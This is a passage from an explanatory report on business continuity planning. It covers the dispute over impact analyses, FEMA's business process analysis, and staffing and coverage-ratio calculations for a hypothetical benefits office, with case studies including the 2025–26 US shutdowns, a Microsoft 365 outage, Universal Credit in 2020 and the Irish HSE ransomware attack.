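Some continuity planners think organizations should stop doing impact analyses. Mark Armour and David Lindstedt have promoted an alternative called Adaptive Business Continuity since 2015, first in a manifesto and then in a book, according to Risk and Resilience Hub's *The Big Picture* (2025). In the book they argue that impact analyses and risk assessments quickly become outdated and are not useful for planning. ASIS International's *Book Review* (2018) quotes them calling traditional continuity plans "too much effort for too little value." They also think planners can start without explicit support from executives,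 whereas ISO relies on top managers to set the priorities.

The complaint about effort is plausible. A large organization may have hundreds of activities, and each needs an owner to rate several types of harm at several points in time. By the time the last answers arrive, the organization may have replaced some of its systems or closed an office. Lindstedt, in *Estimated value realisation*, compared how long the two approaches take to deliver value and concluded that the adaptive approach may be 18 to 20 times faster in some phases. But these estimates come from one of that approach's founders and may have a wide margin of error. Producing a plan faster also does not necessarily mean choosing priorities better.

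Another objection is that the right order for restoring services always depends on what has happened. ASIS International's *For Business Continuity, Accept the Unexpected* makes this point, though it still calls impact analysis a potentially invaluable tool. If the benefits office lost most of its staff the day after payday, regular payments could wait until the next one fell due, and the few people left could spend the first days on hardship payments and urgent claims. A manager who followed the table rigidly would waste effort, but the table also makes it easier to change the order, because it shows that the three-day limit assumed a disruption on payday.

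Defenders of impact analysis say that without it an organization has no basis for its priorities. *Analyzing the I in BIA*, published by the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body, calls skipping the maximum tolerable downtime "the first fatal mistake," because managers who have not decided what is unacceptable cannot know what is acceptable. Another practitioner, in About Resilience's *Technical Review*, accuses the Adaptive writers of spreading inaccurate and misleading information about the traditional method.

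Continuity Insights reported that a survey by the trade site Continuity Central also found impact analysis vital to business continuity. This is weak evidence, since people who do such analyses for a living have reason to value them. Continuity Central's editor, David Honour, asked how much of this information an organization can realistically produce with the resources it has. According to *Debating the Value of the BIA* in Continuity Insights, Lindstedt has since argued that much of the dispute comes from a misunderstanding.

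None of this evidence shows whether organizations with an impact analysis recover better than those without one. The critics' best argument is that the results go out of date, but this applies much more to some parts of the analysis than to others. The list of staff, software and suppliers behind regular payments might be wrong within months. But a new computer system will not change the one-day limit on hardship payments, because that limit depends on how long people can go without food or heating.

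A small organization could therefore do the first half of the analysis carefully and keep the rest short. The benefits office's managers could probably agree on six time limits in an afternoon and review them once a year, the interval ISO gives as an example. They would then collect detailed information only for the four prioritized functions. ISO advises against delaying the analysis because information is incomplete.

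AI might also reduce the effort. BCI's *Throwing the BIA Baby Out with Bathwater?* suggests that it could enliven the exercise by providing genuine analysis. An AI-run organization would have to use it carefully, because its managers would need to understand and defend the limits when the agents that had helped set them were switched off.

### The third edition of ISO 22301

ISO is revising the standard. In spring 2026 the third edition was a committee draft, an early stage at which members of the responsible committee review the text. ISO's *Security and resilience* entry for the draft lists May 10, 2026, as the end of the comment period. A committee draft normally goes through a wider vote before publication. Until the new edition appears, organizations will continue to use the 2019 edition with a short amendment from 2024.

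The basic approach will probably survive, since ISO's *Security and resilience* summary of the draft still refers to a capacity that the organization has set in advance. The detailed steps could change more. ISO said that the 2019 edition contained no new requirements, but the *ISO 22301 Transition Gap Guide* from NQA, a certification body, described that edition's clause on impact analysis as more prescriptive. The 2019 edition introduced impact types and criteria, added an explicit step for identifying prioritized activities, and separated the maximum tolerable downtime from the RTO.

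In February 2026, ISO confirmed the 2021 version of the companion guide on impact analysis, so that guide is not changing for now. But ISO has started drafting a new edition of ISO 22313, its general guidance on using ISO 22301.

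## Working out what each function needs and whether the remaining staff can supply it

The benefits office has decided to resume hardship payments within 12 hours of a disruption. To find out whether it can, planners need to know who may approve a payment, which software sends it, and how many caseworkers will be available to handle requests.

US agencies collect these details in a *business process analysis* (BPA), a step-by-step record of the people, systems, data, sites and partners that a function needs. FEMA makes the mission owner and the staff who do the work mainly responsible for the analysis.

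### What one function needs

FEMA's 2024 procedure has 11 steps, which agencies may merge or rearrange. The table applies the steps to hardship payments, and the entries in its last column are invented.

| Step | What planners record | Hardship payments |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outputs | The product, its deadline and any acceptable changes | A payment to everyone who qualifies, within a day; a flat amount will do |
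| 2–3. People | Leaders who must make decisions; number and skills of staff | A manager who can approve payments; 45 caseworkers |
| 4. Systems | Equipment and software, with their owners | Case system, payment software, telephones |
| 5. Data | Records, where they are and how old they may be | Claimants' bank details, at most a day old |
| 6. Sites | Space, security and network access | A secure office, or remote access for most staff |
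| 7. Supporting activities | Internal work without which the function would fail | Keeping the computers running |
| 8. Outside partners | Organizations and infrastructure beyond the office's control | The bank, the telephone company, the software host |
| 9. Narrative | How the work runs from start to finish | Take the request, check identity and need, approve, pay, record |
| 10. Budget | The cost of at least 30 days | Wages, overtime and the payments themselves |
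| 11. Validation | Confirmation that the record is right | The head of hardship payments checks every entry |

An entry describing what a function needs is useful only if someone can check it. FEMA's model staff entry lists four licensed civil engineers with secret clearance and experience in road and bridge safety, who must be at the alternate site within eight hours. A planner can find out in a morning whether the agency has four such people, but couldn't check an entry that said "adequate engineering staff."

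Planners start with the outputs because these determine how much of everything else the function needs. FEMA asks planners whether the output may change in an emergency, and later whether the function can run at a reduced level. Planners who skip these questions will record the normal process with its normal staff. FEMA's *Business Process Analysis and Business Impact Analysis User Guide* (2019), which describes an earlier, nine-step version of the analysis, has organizations describe normal operations clearly so that they can write guidelines for an emergency. The benefits office therefore needs two descriptions of hardship payments: the usual one, in which caseworkers calculate each amount, and a shorter one, in which they pay a flat sum.

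Lacking a small entry can stop a function as completely as lacking a large one. If only one manager can approve payments and that manager is ill, the 45 caseworkers can do the rest of the work but cannot pay anyone. The office can repeat last month's regular payments only if it has a copy of last month's payment file that the disruption did not affect.

The 2019 version covered dependencies inside and outside the organization in a single step. FEMA now separates them, which makes sense because the benefits office can order its own technicians to repair the payment system first but can only ask its bank to do the same. FEMA suggests asking partners whether they have their own continuity plans.

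### Following dependencies to the end

A list of essential functions is incomplete until it includes everything those functions depend on. Planners start with the functions, add what each one needs, then add what those additions need, and stop when they find nothing new. For example, hardship payments need the case system, the case system needs a login service, and the login service needs one of the two technicians who know how to restart it. The technicians aren't on the office's list of six functions, but hardship payments will stop if the login service needs restarting while both are away.

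FEMA would class the technicians' work as an essential supporting activity (ESA) because hardship payments would fail without it, but it would not class the staff newsletter as one.

A supporting activity usually has to resume before the function it supports. If the target for resuming hardship payments is 12 hours, and caseworkers need three hours after logging in to check records and send the first payments, the technicians have only nine hours to restore access. The technicians' managers might have set a limit of two days, which would be reasonable if the technicians supported only the statistics team.

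Deferred functions can also contain essential tasks. Suppose the bank accepts a payment file only after somebody has checked it against a list of suspect accounts, which a fraud investigator updates every morning. If the office defers fraud investigation, the updates stop, and payments soon stop too. The planners could have the support team update the list and still defer the rest of the investigators' work. They would probably discover the problem only by following a payment from start to finish, which is a good reason to write the narrative in step 9 with the people who do the work.

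FEMA also requires agencies to tell internal offices and outside partners when an essential function depends on them. A technician who doesn't know about the dependency may spend the first morning repairing the wrong system.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Outside partners depend on partners of their own, and a failure among those can stop a function even when its direct suppliers are all working. On November 12, 2026, many customers lost access to Microsoft's email service and many of its other online office products. The outage lasted from 16:20 UTC until 16:10 the next day, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026), the consultancy 365Fanatic's summary of Microsoft's final report. Access varied by region, and some customers still had partial service.

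Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a hidden Windows defect in the gateway servers that connect users to its email service. The servers stopped responding under the load created when three ordinary conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had shifted to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the outage also affected products that relied on the email service, including Universal Print, which connects users to office printers. A planner who listed a printer as equipment would probably not have thought to list an email server under outside partners.

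The effects spread beyond Microsoft's customers. Chan reported in *Microsoft struggles to restore email and other services in a global outage* (2026) that British police forces could not receive crime reports online, and that pharmacies warned of late prescriptions because the outage had disrupted National Health Service email. In Hong Kong, the head of an aluminum firm could not get updates from US customers through Outlook and said that a longer outage could affect production. A manufacturer can lose orders this way even if it uses another email supplier, because its customers' email is down. In *When Microsoft went down, the phone picked up the slack* (2026), Kerner called this a blind spot in companies' continuity planning.

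OpenAI and Anthropic also had trouble connecting their AI products to Microsoft's tools. An AI agent that collected its work from an Outlook mailbox could therefore have stalled even while its model was running normally.

The cost of the outage is hard to judge. Haranas, Burke and Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Outage*, quoted the head of a technology reseller as saying that companies had lost "millions and millions of dollars," but the reseller was already looking into alternatives to Microsoft's hosted email for its customers. Another technology provider said none of its customers had complained, and thought businesses were more resilient because they had several ways to communicate. The Indian airline IndiGo lost email support but kept its other support channels and its flights running.

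An outage of 23 hours and 50 minutes would have fallen just within the invented benefits office's one-day limit for hardship payments, but the backlog of emails still had to be delivered. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 Outage* that Microsoft was still monitoring that backlog on Friday evening and did not declare the incident resolved until 04:15 UTC on Saturday. Someone who had emailed a request for food money on Thursday evening could easily have waited more than a day.

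Some companies relied on telephones as a substitute, but a substitute for a system often needs more people. If a hardship request takes 20 minutes by email and 25 by telephone, work that needed 45 caseworkers now needs about 56. Planners who record the telephone as a backup in step 4 need to return to step 3 and change the number of staff.

Companies often learn about hidden dependencies only from an outage. CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage* describes ABM, a technology firm that specialized in Microsoft products but still lost some of its tools when Amazon's cloud failed in 2025. To find such dependencies earlier, a company can ask each partner which other companies' failures would stop its service. Asking only whether the partner has a continuity plan would not reveal them.

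### How many people the office needs

Once the office knows what each function needs, it can add up the staff. It normally employs 400 people. For each function, the number needed during a disruption is roughly

Staff needed = normal staff × change in demand × minimum service level

The office expects demand for hardship payments to rise by half, so it needs 30 × 1.5 × 100% = 45 caseworkers for them instead of the usual 30. Running new claims at 30 percent of the normal level takes 170 × 30% = 51 people, and running appeals at 20 percent takes 40 × 20% = 8. Support can shrink only from 40 people to 30, because computers need nearly as much attention when fewer people use them.

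| Function | Normal staff | Needed at first | From day 10 | From day 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular payments | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Hardship payments | 30 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| New claims | 170 | 0 | 51 | 51 |
| Appeals | 40 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Fraud investigation | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Statistics | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Support | 40 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 400 | 115 | 166 | 174 |

The number of staff needed grows during the disruption because functions with longer time limits restart later. A manager who saw on day 5 that 115 people were enough might send the rest home or lend them to another agency and then be short of staff on day 10.

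The formula is least reliable for small teams. Eight people can do a fifth of the appeals work only if they include someone with the authority to decide an appeal. This is why FEMA asks for skills and permissions as well as staff numbers.

### Enough people, but in the wrong jobs

Suppose an epidemic keeps 40 percent of the staff away. The office has 240 people left and never needs more than 174, so it seems to have 66 to spare.

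If absence falls evenly, however, each team has 60 percent of its usual staff. The hardship payments team has 18 people and needs 45, so it lacks 27. Regular payments has 24 and needs 40, so it lacks 16. Support has 24 and needs 30, so it lacks 6. The most urgent work is therefore short 49 people, while 102 people are still working on new claims. Without help, the hardship team could handle only two-fifths of the requests.

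The office can fill those gaps only if 49 of the people who come to work have already trained for a second job. They also need accounts on the right systems and permission to use them. A statistician who knows how to make a hardship payment still can't make one without access to the payment system, and can't get access if the only person who can grant it is out sick.

Training only 49 people would not be enough, since about 40 percent of them would be absent too. To have an average of 49 at work, the office has to train about 82 (49 ÷ 0.6), but the actual number at work will vary. If each member of the usual hardship team independently had a 40 percent chance of being absent, between 13 and 23 would typically be at work. The real range is probably wider, because people in the same office infect each other.

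It makes sense to train the people whose own work can wait longest. Of the 80 people on the fraud and statistics teams, 48 would be at work, and one person from appeals would bring the total to the 49 needed. All 102 remaining claims staff could then stay on claims.

### The coverage ratio

The *coverage ratio* makes it easier to compare plans. It is the number of staff available divided by the number needed to run all essential functions at their minimum service levels. With 240 people available and 174 needed, the ratio is 240 ÷ 174, or about 1.38. If the ratio is below 1, the office cannot meet all its minimum levels, however well it assigns people.

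A ratio above 1 does not guarantee that every function has enough staff. In the first days of the epidemic, the office's ratio is 240 ÷ 115 = 2.09, but the ratio for hardship payments alone is 18 ÷ 45 = 0.40. Planners should therefore also calculate the ratio for each function, counting only people who can do that work. For the whole office, they should use the highest staffing need during the disruption, or the ratio will make the plan look better than it is.

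If 60 percent of the staff are away, the 160 who remain are enough for the first ten days. From day 10, regular payments, hardship payments and support still take 115 people, which leaves 45 for new claims, about 26 percent of normal. From day 21, appeals take eight of those 45, which leaves 37 for new claims, about 22 percent of normal. The coverage ratio is now 160 ÷ 174 = 0.92.

The office chose 30 percent because about that share of claims is urgent, so a drop to 22 percent would leave more than a quarter of the urgent claims undecided.

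Cross-training becomes the larger problem. If absences are spread evenly, the three most urgent teams are short 71 people. To expect 71 trained substitutes when only 40 percent of staff come to work, the office would have to train about 178 of the 290 people in its other teams. Few offices would pay for that. The office might spend less by simplifying hardship payments enough that a new person could learn the work in a day.

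### Where the 40 percent came from

The 40 percent figure comes from planning for an influenza pandemic. CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota, reported in 2006 that the federal government's new pandemic plan expected absence from work to peak at up to 40 percent during community outbreaks. A planner who assumes 40 percent for a whole month is therefore more cautious than the plan.

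Illness explains only part of the figure. A chapter of the plan, *U.S. Government Planning for a Pandemic* (2006), estimates that each influenza pandemic of the 20th century made about 30 percent of the world's population ill. If 30 percent of a workforce fell ill over seven weeks and each person missed one week, an average of about 4 percent would be ill at a time. Even if the peak were three times the average, only about 13 percent would be ill at once. Most of the other absentees would have to be healthy. The chapter expects some of them to stay away to care for relatives or because health officials had advised them to limit contact with others.

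Many of those people can now work from home. *Guidance for Federal Department Planning* (2006), an appendix to the plan, advised employers to set policies for telecommuting and improve the technology for it. Many offices kept running this way during the COVID-19 pandemic. If 13 percent of an office's staff were ill and 27 percent stayed away for other reasons, but two-thirds of the second group could work from home, the office would lose 22 percent of its staff's work instead of 40 percent. A hospital or a bus company would gain much less from remote work.

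FEMA's 2024 procedure sets no absence rate for the BPA. It lets agencies use telework to keep essential functions running, but no function can rely on telework alone, because telework is voluntary and fails if power or communications fail. For office work, a 40 percent absence rate is now more useful for testing a plan than for forecasting absences, and a planner can test 20 and 60 percent just as easily.

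Other parts of the 2006 guidance are more useful today. It told employers to prepare for demand to rise or fall, and to train contractors, retirees and employees from other jobs. It also told schools to expect at least two waves of illness, each lasting about six to eight weeks. A benefits office's 30-day plan would run out midway through the first wave.

### Choosing what to cut

When the coverage ratio is below 1, somebody has to decide which functions miss their minimum levels. In mathematical terms, the office wants the least total harm that its staff hours and skills allow:

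Minimize Σⱼ Hⱼ(sⱼ)

subject to

- Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ Tᵢ for each group of staff i
- Σᵢ xᵢⱼ ≥ wⱼsⱼ for each function j
- xᵢⱼ = 0 if group i lacks the skills for function j

Here sⱼ is the service level of function j, and Hⱼ(sⱼ) is the harm from running it at that level. Group i spends xᵢⱼ hours on function j and can work Tᵢ hours in total, and function j needs wⱼ hours at full service. Support counts as a function too, with the extra condition that it must be large enough for the others to run.

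With 160 people, the hard choice is where to put the eight who could do either appeals or new claims. They could run appeals at the minimum level or raise new claims from 22 to 26 percent. Suppose that between day 21 and day 30 they could decide 120 urgent claims or 40 urgent appeals. They should all work on claims if each late decision did the same harm, but on appeals if a late appeal did four times as much harm because those families were about to lose their homes.

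Operations researchers have studied allocation problems like this for decades, and their methods apply directly to continuity planning. For example, working down a ranked list can give a poor answer when functions need a minimum number of people to run at all. Suppose ten people are available. Function A needs six people and prevents 60 units of harm, while functions B and C need five each and prevent 45 each. A ranks first by both total harm prevented and harm prevented per person, but staffing it leaves only four people, too few to run B or C. Running B and C instead would prevent 90 units of harm rather than 60.

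Planners can also use this kind of model to find where training would help most. They add one more cross-trained person, solve the problem again and see how much the harm falls. The model can include several scarce resources at once, such as staff, computers and desks, and can let people change jobs as each time limit approaches.

Even so, the FEMA and ISO methods mostly produce ranked lists, probably mainly because nobody has a good measure of Hⱼ. The ratings in an impact analysis are ranks, so adding them has the same problem as multiplying FEMA's risk scores. Planners also don't know in advance who will be missing. A manager who has lost most of the office's computers can still read a list on paper, and leaders can discuss a list and defend it in public more easily than a solver's output.

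The office can get much of the benefit of both by working out good staff assignments in advance for absence rates of 20, 40 and 60 percent, checking whether the ranked list would lead to roughly the same choices, and noting the exceptions on the list.

### Backlogs and tired staff

How the office uses its spare people also affects how long the harm lasts. Suppose 40 percent of the staff are away for 30 days and the office processes new claims only at the minimum level. By the end, the backlog is 24 days' worth of claims. When everybody returns, the claims team can keep up with new applications but has no spare capacity to reduce the backlog. If staff take the oldest claims first, someone who applies on day 30 waits 24 days, 10 days past the limit of 14, even though the emergency is over.

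Suppose the fraud and statistics staff fill most of the gaps in urgent work, so that all 102 available claims staff keep deciding claims from the first day. Together they work at 60 percent of the normal rate, and the backlog after 30 days is 12 days' worth. No applicant waits longer than 12 days, so the office stays within its limit even if nobody picks out the urgent cases. If the full claims team then worked 10 percent longer hours, it would clear this backlog in 120 days, compared with 240 days for the larger one.

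This plan uses all 240 people, which leaves nobody to relieve them. Letting about a tenth of them rest at any time would be wiser. The remaining 216 would still be more than the 174 the office needs, although it would process claims more slowly.

Planners also have to check whether their staffing figures count people at work each day or people employed. The table assumes normal working weeks. If the office needs 45 hardship caseworkers at work every day, including weekends, and each works five days a week, it needs to employ 63.

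Overtime can close a small gap. With a coverage ratio of 0.92, people who normally work 40 hours a week would have to work 40 ÷ 0.92, or about 43.5 hours, which most could probably manage for a month. With a ratio of 0.67, they would have to work about 60 hours. Tired people work more slowly, make more mistakes and are more likely to fall ill, so the extra hours would produce less than calculated. Mistakes also create work for others, such as when a caseworker sends money to the wrong account at the end of a 12-hour day and a colleague has to correct it the next morning.

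## What happened when organizations ran on a reduced core

The benefits office is hypothetical, so nobody can check whether its managers chose the right work to defer. Real governments, hospitals and manufacturers have made the same choice, sometimes with a plan and sometimes within hours of losing their computers. Their records show which functions they stopped and, in several cases, how soon they had to restart them.

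### Who keeps working in a US government shutdown

A shutdown begins when Congress fails to approve agencies' annual funding in time. The Antideficiency Act then forbids agencies to spend money they do not have or to accept unpaid work, with a few exceptions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Shutdowns and Executive Branch Operations* (2025), some employees are *exempt* because their pay comes from another source, such as fees, and they work as usual. Employees who depend on annual funding stay at work only if they are *excepted*, usually because they protect life or property, because another law requires or implies their work, or because the President needs them to carry out constitutional duties. Agencies *furlough* everyone else, putting them on temporary unpaid leave.

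The exception for life and property applies to emergencies. It doesn't cover regular functions that an agency could suspend without imminently threatening life or property, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026), a history of shutdowns at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

In a shutdown, government lawyers ask where a function's money comes from and whether stopping it would be dangerous now, while continuity planners ask how long it can wait. These questions can lead to different decisions. Immigration offices funded by fees keep processing applications that could probably wait a month, while a function has a weak claim to stay open at the start of a shutdown if stopping it would do no harm in the first week but great harm in the fifth. DHS uses the word "essential" only in its continuity planning, and executive agencies now mostly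 avoid it in shutdowns.

Shutdown plans also focus on short lapses in funding. Agencies must describe what they will do in a lapse of one to five days, then list what would change in a longer one. The shutdown that began on October 1, 2025, lasted 43 days.

Most federal employees worked through the shutdown. Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, reports in *Shutdown Reflections* (2025) that about 62 percent of the civilian workforce, or 1.3 million people, were exempt. Roughly 400,000 more were excepted and worked without pay, and agencies furloughed another 400,000. The Congressional Budget Office's *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effects of the Government Shutdown* (2025), which relied partly on agencies' plans, put the average number on furlough at 650,000. Even on that higher count, the government kept more than two-thirds of its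 staff working, so the shutdown is little evidence of how a whole organization would run with a tenth of its people, though some individual agencies came much closer to that level.

### The price index that could not wait

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the consumer price index, the main US measure of inflation. Its shutdown plan kept only one of its roughly 2,000 employees at work, the commissioner, according to Bloomberg Government's *BLS Recalls Staff to Ready September CPI Report by Month's End* (2025). By the ninth day of the shutdown, the White House budget office had told the bureau to bring people back and finish the September index.

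The reason was a deadline at another agency. The Social Security Administration uses the index to calculate the yearly increase in benefits, which it must by law publish before November 1, as Axios' *The BLS is prepping a delayed inflation report* (2025) reported. Officials had noted in the shutdown plan that a late index might affect the announcement, but they had not kept anyone at work for that reason.

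The bureau could have worked out the time limit in advance. It had finished collecting September's prices before the shutdown, and turning them into an index takes eight to ten working days. To finish by Friday, October 31, staff had to start by October 20, or earlier if Social Security needed time for its own calculation. The function could therefore wait about two and a half weeks. It also needed only a small fraction of the bureau's staff, usually dozens of economists and computer specialists, according to Bloomberg Government. The bureau published the index on October 24, nine days late.

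The Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no prices for October 2025, and that work could not be deferred. In its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the bureau says that collecting the prices afterward would have been costly and potentially inaccurate. It used September's prices instead. For rents, it used April's figures, because it visits each group of homes only once every six months. If rents were rising by 0.3 percent a month, the rent index would have been about 0.3 percent too low from October until the following April, when the bureau returned to the same homes. The government also lost October's household survey, the source of the unemployment rate, and the bureau said it would not collect those answers retroactively.

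The shutdown plan treated gathering prices and publishing the index as one function. Publishing can wait for weeks, but gathering cannot, because shops change their prices. The invented benefits office's plan has the same weakness. It allows statistics to stop for up to 90 days, which is reasonable for a report based on stored payment records but wrong for a monthly survey of claimants.

Farm aid also came back before the shutdown ended. The Agriculture Department had furloughed two-thirds of its Farm Service Agency employees, including most county office staff, according to Iowa State University's *Government Shutdown Impact on Farmers*. On October 23, the department reopened about 2,100 offices to give farmers access to $3 billion in aid from existing programs, as PBS News' *USDA reopening some offices during government shutdown* (2025) reported. Each office had two paid workers and handled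 only some of its usual business. This was a minimum service level, but the department set it only in the fourth week of the shutdown.

Both recalls were fairly easy because the furloughed staff were healthy, knew their jobs and still had working computers. An agency that had lost those staff to an epidemic, or their computers to an attack, could not have corrected its list by calling people back.

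### Essential workers without pay

Air traffic controllers were correctly kept at work from the start, because everyone agreed that they protect life. But they were not paid, and after about a month too few of them were coming in.

The Federal Aviation Administration's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) describes growing delays, unpredictable staff shortages and fatigue. The agency ordered airlines to cut daytime domestic flights at 40 busy airports by 4 percent on November 7 and to increase the cut in steps to 10 percent a week later. Airlines canceled more than 10,100 flights between November 7 and November 12, according to Mahomet Daily.

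The order is a good example of how to lower a service level, because the FAA stated exactly which services could be cut. A facility short of controllers could stop giving radar help to private pilots who fly by sight, stop handling their practice approaches, and refuse to serve parachute flights. Commercial rocket launches could take place only at night. Airlines could choose which flights to cancel, within limits. One rule capped the cuts under any single operating certificate at 15 percent, to keep airlines from cutting mostly regional routes. Airlines know their schedules far better than the FAA does, but they also have a reason to protect their most profitable flights, which are not necessarily the ones passengers most need.

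The Department of Transportation held the flight cuts at 6 percent, so they never reached 10 percent. The FAA counts *staffing triggers*, alerts that a facility has too few controllers for normal service. These fell from 81 on November 8 to four on November 12, the day the shutdown ended, according to the department's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy & FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford Freeze* (2025). The department linked the drop to the prospect of back pay, which is plausible given the timing, but four days of figures cannot prove it.

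DHS had the same problem in 2026, for longer. Its funding lapsed for three days from January 31 and for another 76 days from February 14. The Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not get their funding until June 10. The department planned to furlough only 8.4 percent of its staff.

About 50,000 airport security officers worked without pay for most of that time. Absence averaged about 6 percent nationally in the first month, compared with the usual 2 percent, according to FEDagent's *TSA Absences Spike as DHS Shutdown Nears One Month*. That was well below the 40 percent a planner might have allowed for, but at Houston's Hobby airport, 53 percent of officers stayed away on March 8. By March 16, the national figure had reached 10 percent, with 30 percent absent at New York's Kennedy airport, according to ASIS International's *10 Percent of TSA Agents Call Off Work During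 Partial Shutdown*. An officer working in another state cannot staff a checkpoint in Houston, so the national average is a poor guide to whether a particular checkpoint can open.

On March 27, the President ordered DHS to pay the officers with money Congress had provided the year before. By the end, more than 1,110 officers had resigned. That was only about 2 percent of them, but Time (2026) reported that a replacement needs four to six months of training, so the airports that lost officers would be short-staffed long after the funding returned.

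A staffing table like the benefits office's assumes that everyone on it will come to work. Most people will for a few weeks, even under bad conditions, but after that they may need another job to pay the rent. A plan that depends on them for longer has to include whatever keeps them coming to work. The shutdown plans left this out because the law did not allow it. In *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill*, Heckman (2026) reported that the bill, passed at the start of September 2026, removed the threat of another shutdown for the time being.

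### Work that stayed stopped

Most furloughed work never led to staff being recalled, and much of it was prevention or upkeep. The Congressional Research Service cites testimony from several parts of DHS. The department's cybersecurity agency furloughed about 60 percent of its staff and paused or cut back its proactive services, such as helping companies find weaknesses before attackers do. The Coast Guard expected to stop safety inspections of commercial vessels, routine patrols and maintenance of navigation aids. It also stopped issuing credentials to merchant sailors, and 15,000 were waiting by the end of March 2026. A Coast Guard admiral warned that delays in buying spare parts could create a backlog that takes years to clear.

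It is hard to say whether deferring this work was a mistake. Investigators may never connect a ship's sinking with an inspection missed a year earlier, and the inspections may still have been worth doing even if no ship sinks.

DHS reversed a different cut, the suspension of PreCheck, on February 22, hours after announcing it. PreCheck gives approved travelers faster airport screening. The reversal was sensible, because closing the faster lanes would probably have made more work for officers by sending those travelers to the ordinary ones. But it also helped that PreCheck has millions of members who would have complained the next morning, while the sailors waiting for credentials were far fewer and much less visible.

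When an agency restarts a function, it shows that somebody with influence missed it. That usually means the function mattered, but the functions it did not restart may have mattered as much to people nobody listened to.

### British benefits in 2020

In spring 2020, as businesses closed for the pandemic, record numbers of people applied for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. The number of claimants rose from three million to six million, and the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had too few staff for the work. It decided to pay new claims promptly and freed staff to do so by reducing its checks for fraud and error.

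The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) moved 6,000 of its 8,000 compliance staff to other work, according to Civil Service World's *NAO sounds alarm over DWP's 'record high' fraud and error rates*. The number of claimants also doubled, leaving about one-eighth as many compliance staff per claimant as before. The department also suspended some of its most important controls.

The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits government departments for Parliament, reported the results over the next two years.

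| Share of spending overpaid | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Credit, whole year | 9.4% in 2019–20 | 14.5% in 2020–21 |
| Universal Credit, by date of claim | 10.9% on claims from before the pandemic | 26.6% on claims from March to June 2020 |
| All benefits except the state pension | 4.8% in 2019–20 | 7.5% in 2020–21 |

The National Audit Office found that the Department for Work and Pensions overpaid £8.3 billion of the £111.4 billion it spent on benefits other than the state pension in 2020–21. At the previous year's rate, it would have overpaid about £5.3 billion, so the missing checks cost roughly £3 billion at most that year. The National Audit Office attributed the increase mainly to the department having to relax its checks during the pandemic, but the new claimants also differed from the old ones. Many were probably self-employed, and their incomes are harder to verify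 even in a normal year. Overpayments connected with self-employment came to £1.456 billion, according to Civil Service World's *Billions lost to fraudsters amid pandemic 'simply unacceptable', DWP told*.

Paying first was still probably the right choice in April 2020. The department can recover some of an overpayment later, but it can't undo a month in which a family had no money for food. The invented benefits office ranks its functions in the same order for the same reason.

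The department's experience casts doubt on the 60 days that the benefits office allows for fraud investigation. A wrong claim costs money every month until somebody finds it. Suppose an office stops checking for three months, accepts 1,000 wrong claims a month, and pays £500 a month on each. By the end of the third month it has lost £3 million. If investigators then take a year to find the 3,000 claims, working at a steady pace, the office loses about another £9 million. Three-quarters of the total cost comes after the checks resume, so planners who set the time limit based only on losses during the disruption will make it far too long.

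DWP took much longer than a year. It reviewed over 900,000 claims that it considered at risk and found something wrong with 11 percent of them, or about 99,000, as rightsnet (2021) reported. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then found another 433,000 flagged cases that the department had not yet checked. In July 2022, more than two years after the surge, the department still had backlogs and had not restored all its controls, according to the National Audit Office (2022).

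The decision was therefore costly because of how long it lasted. The department could have set a date in 2020 for returning the first thousand checkers and sent them to the self-employed claims first.

### Irish hospitals on paper

In 2021, attackers used ransomware to lock the files of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs Ireland's public health service, and demanded payment to unlock them. The Irish government refused to pay. The attack encrypted about 80 percent of the HSE's computer systems, and hospital staff went back to pen and paper, according to a briefing for American hospitals from HHS, the US health department.

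The Stack reported that 31 of the 54 acute hospitals canceled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy. A planner ranking treatments by urgency would not let radiotherapy wait long, since a tumor can start growing again if a course of treatment stops halfway. But the machines depend on computer records of where to aim and how much radiation each patient has already had, so staff can't safely switch to paper as they can for recording temperatures. When an organization loses its computers, it keeps the work that people can do by hand, which may be quite different from the work that matters most.

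Working on paper also takes more people, as using the telephone does during an email outage. A doctor who cannot open a patient's record has to ask the same questions again and sometimes repeat the tests, and someone has to carry the results between departments. A hospital can therefore have a coverage ratio well below 1 even when all its staff are at work.

The HSE had almost no documented plans for restoring its computers after an attack on this scale. Its independent review of the incident found that the effects were far greater and lasted much longer than the HSE had first expected. Recovery took 130 days, according to the Irish Comptroller and Auditor General's *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022). If a hospital had deferred all the work that could wait 30 days, that work would have come due less than a quarter of the way through the recovery.

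The number of canceled appointments doesn't measure how many patients were harmed, and death rates can be misleading. Suppose a hospital normally has 800 routine patients, of whom 1 percent die, and 200 emergency patients, of whom 10 percent die. That makes 28 deaths among 1,000 patients, or 2.8 percent. If the hospital cancels half its routine treatment during an attack, it has 24 deaths among 600 patients, or 4 percent. The death rate rises by more than 40 percent even though the patients it treats get the same care as before.

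Researchers can avoid much of this problem by looking only at patients who were already in the hospital when the attack began, because the attack could not have influenced who those patients were. If they died at a higher rate than similar patients in other weeks, or in hospitals that had no attack, the loss of the computers is a likely cause. This comparison still misses people who suffered because an ambulance had to take them farther away or because they never got an appointment.

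### Norsk Hydro and Jaguar Land Rover

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminum company with 35,000 employees, kept most of its production going after a cyberattack took down its computers in 2019. But Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, stopped making cars for about five weeks after losing its computers to a cyberattack in 2025.

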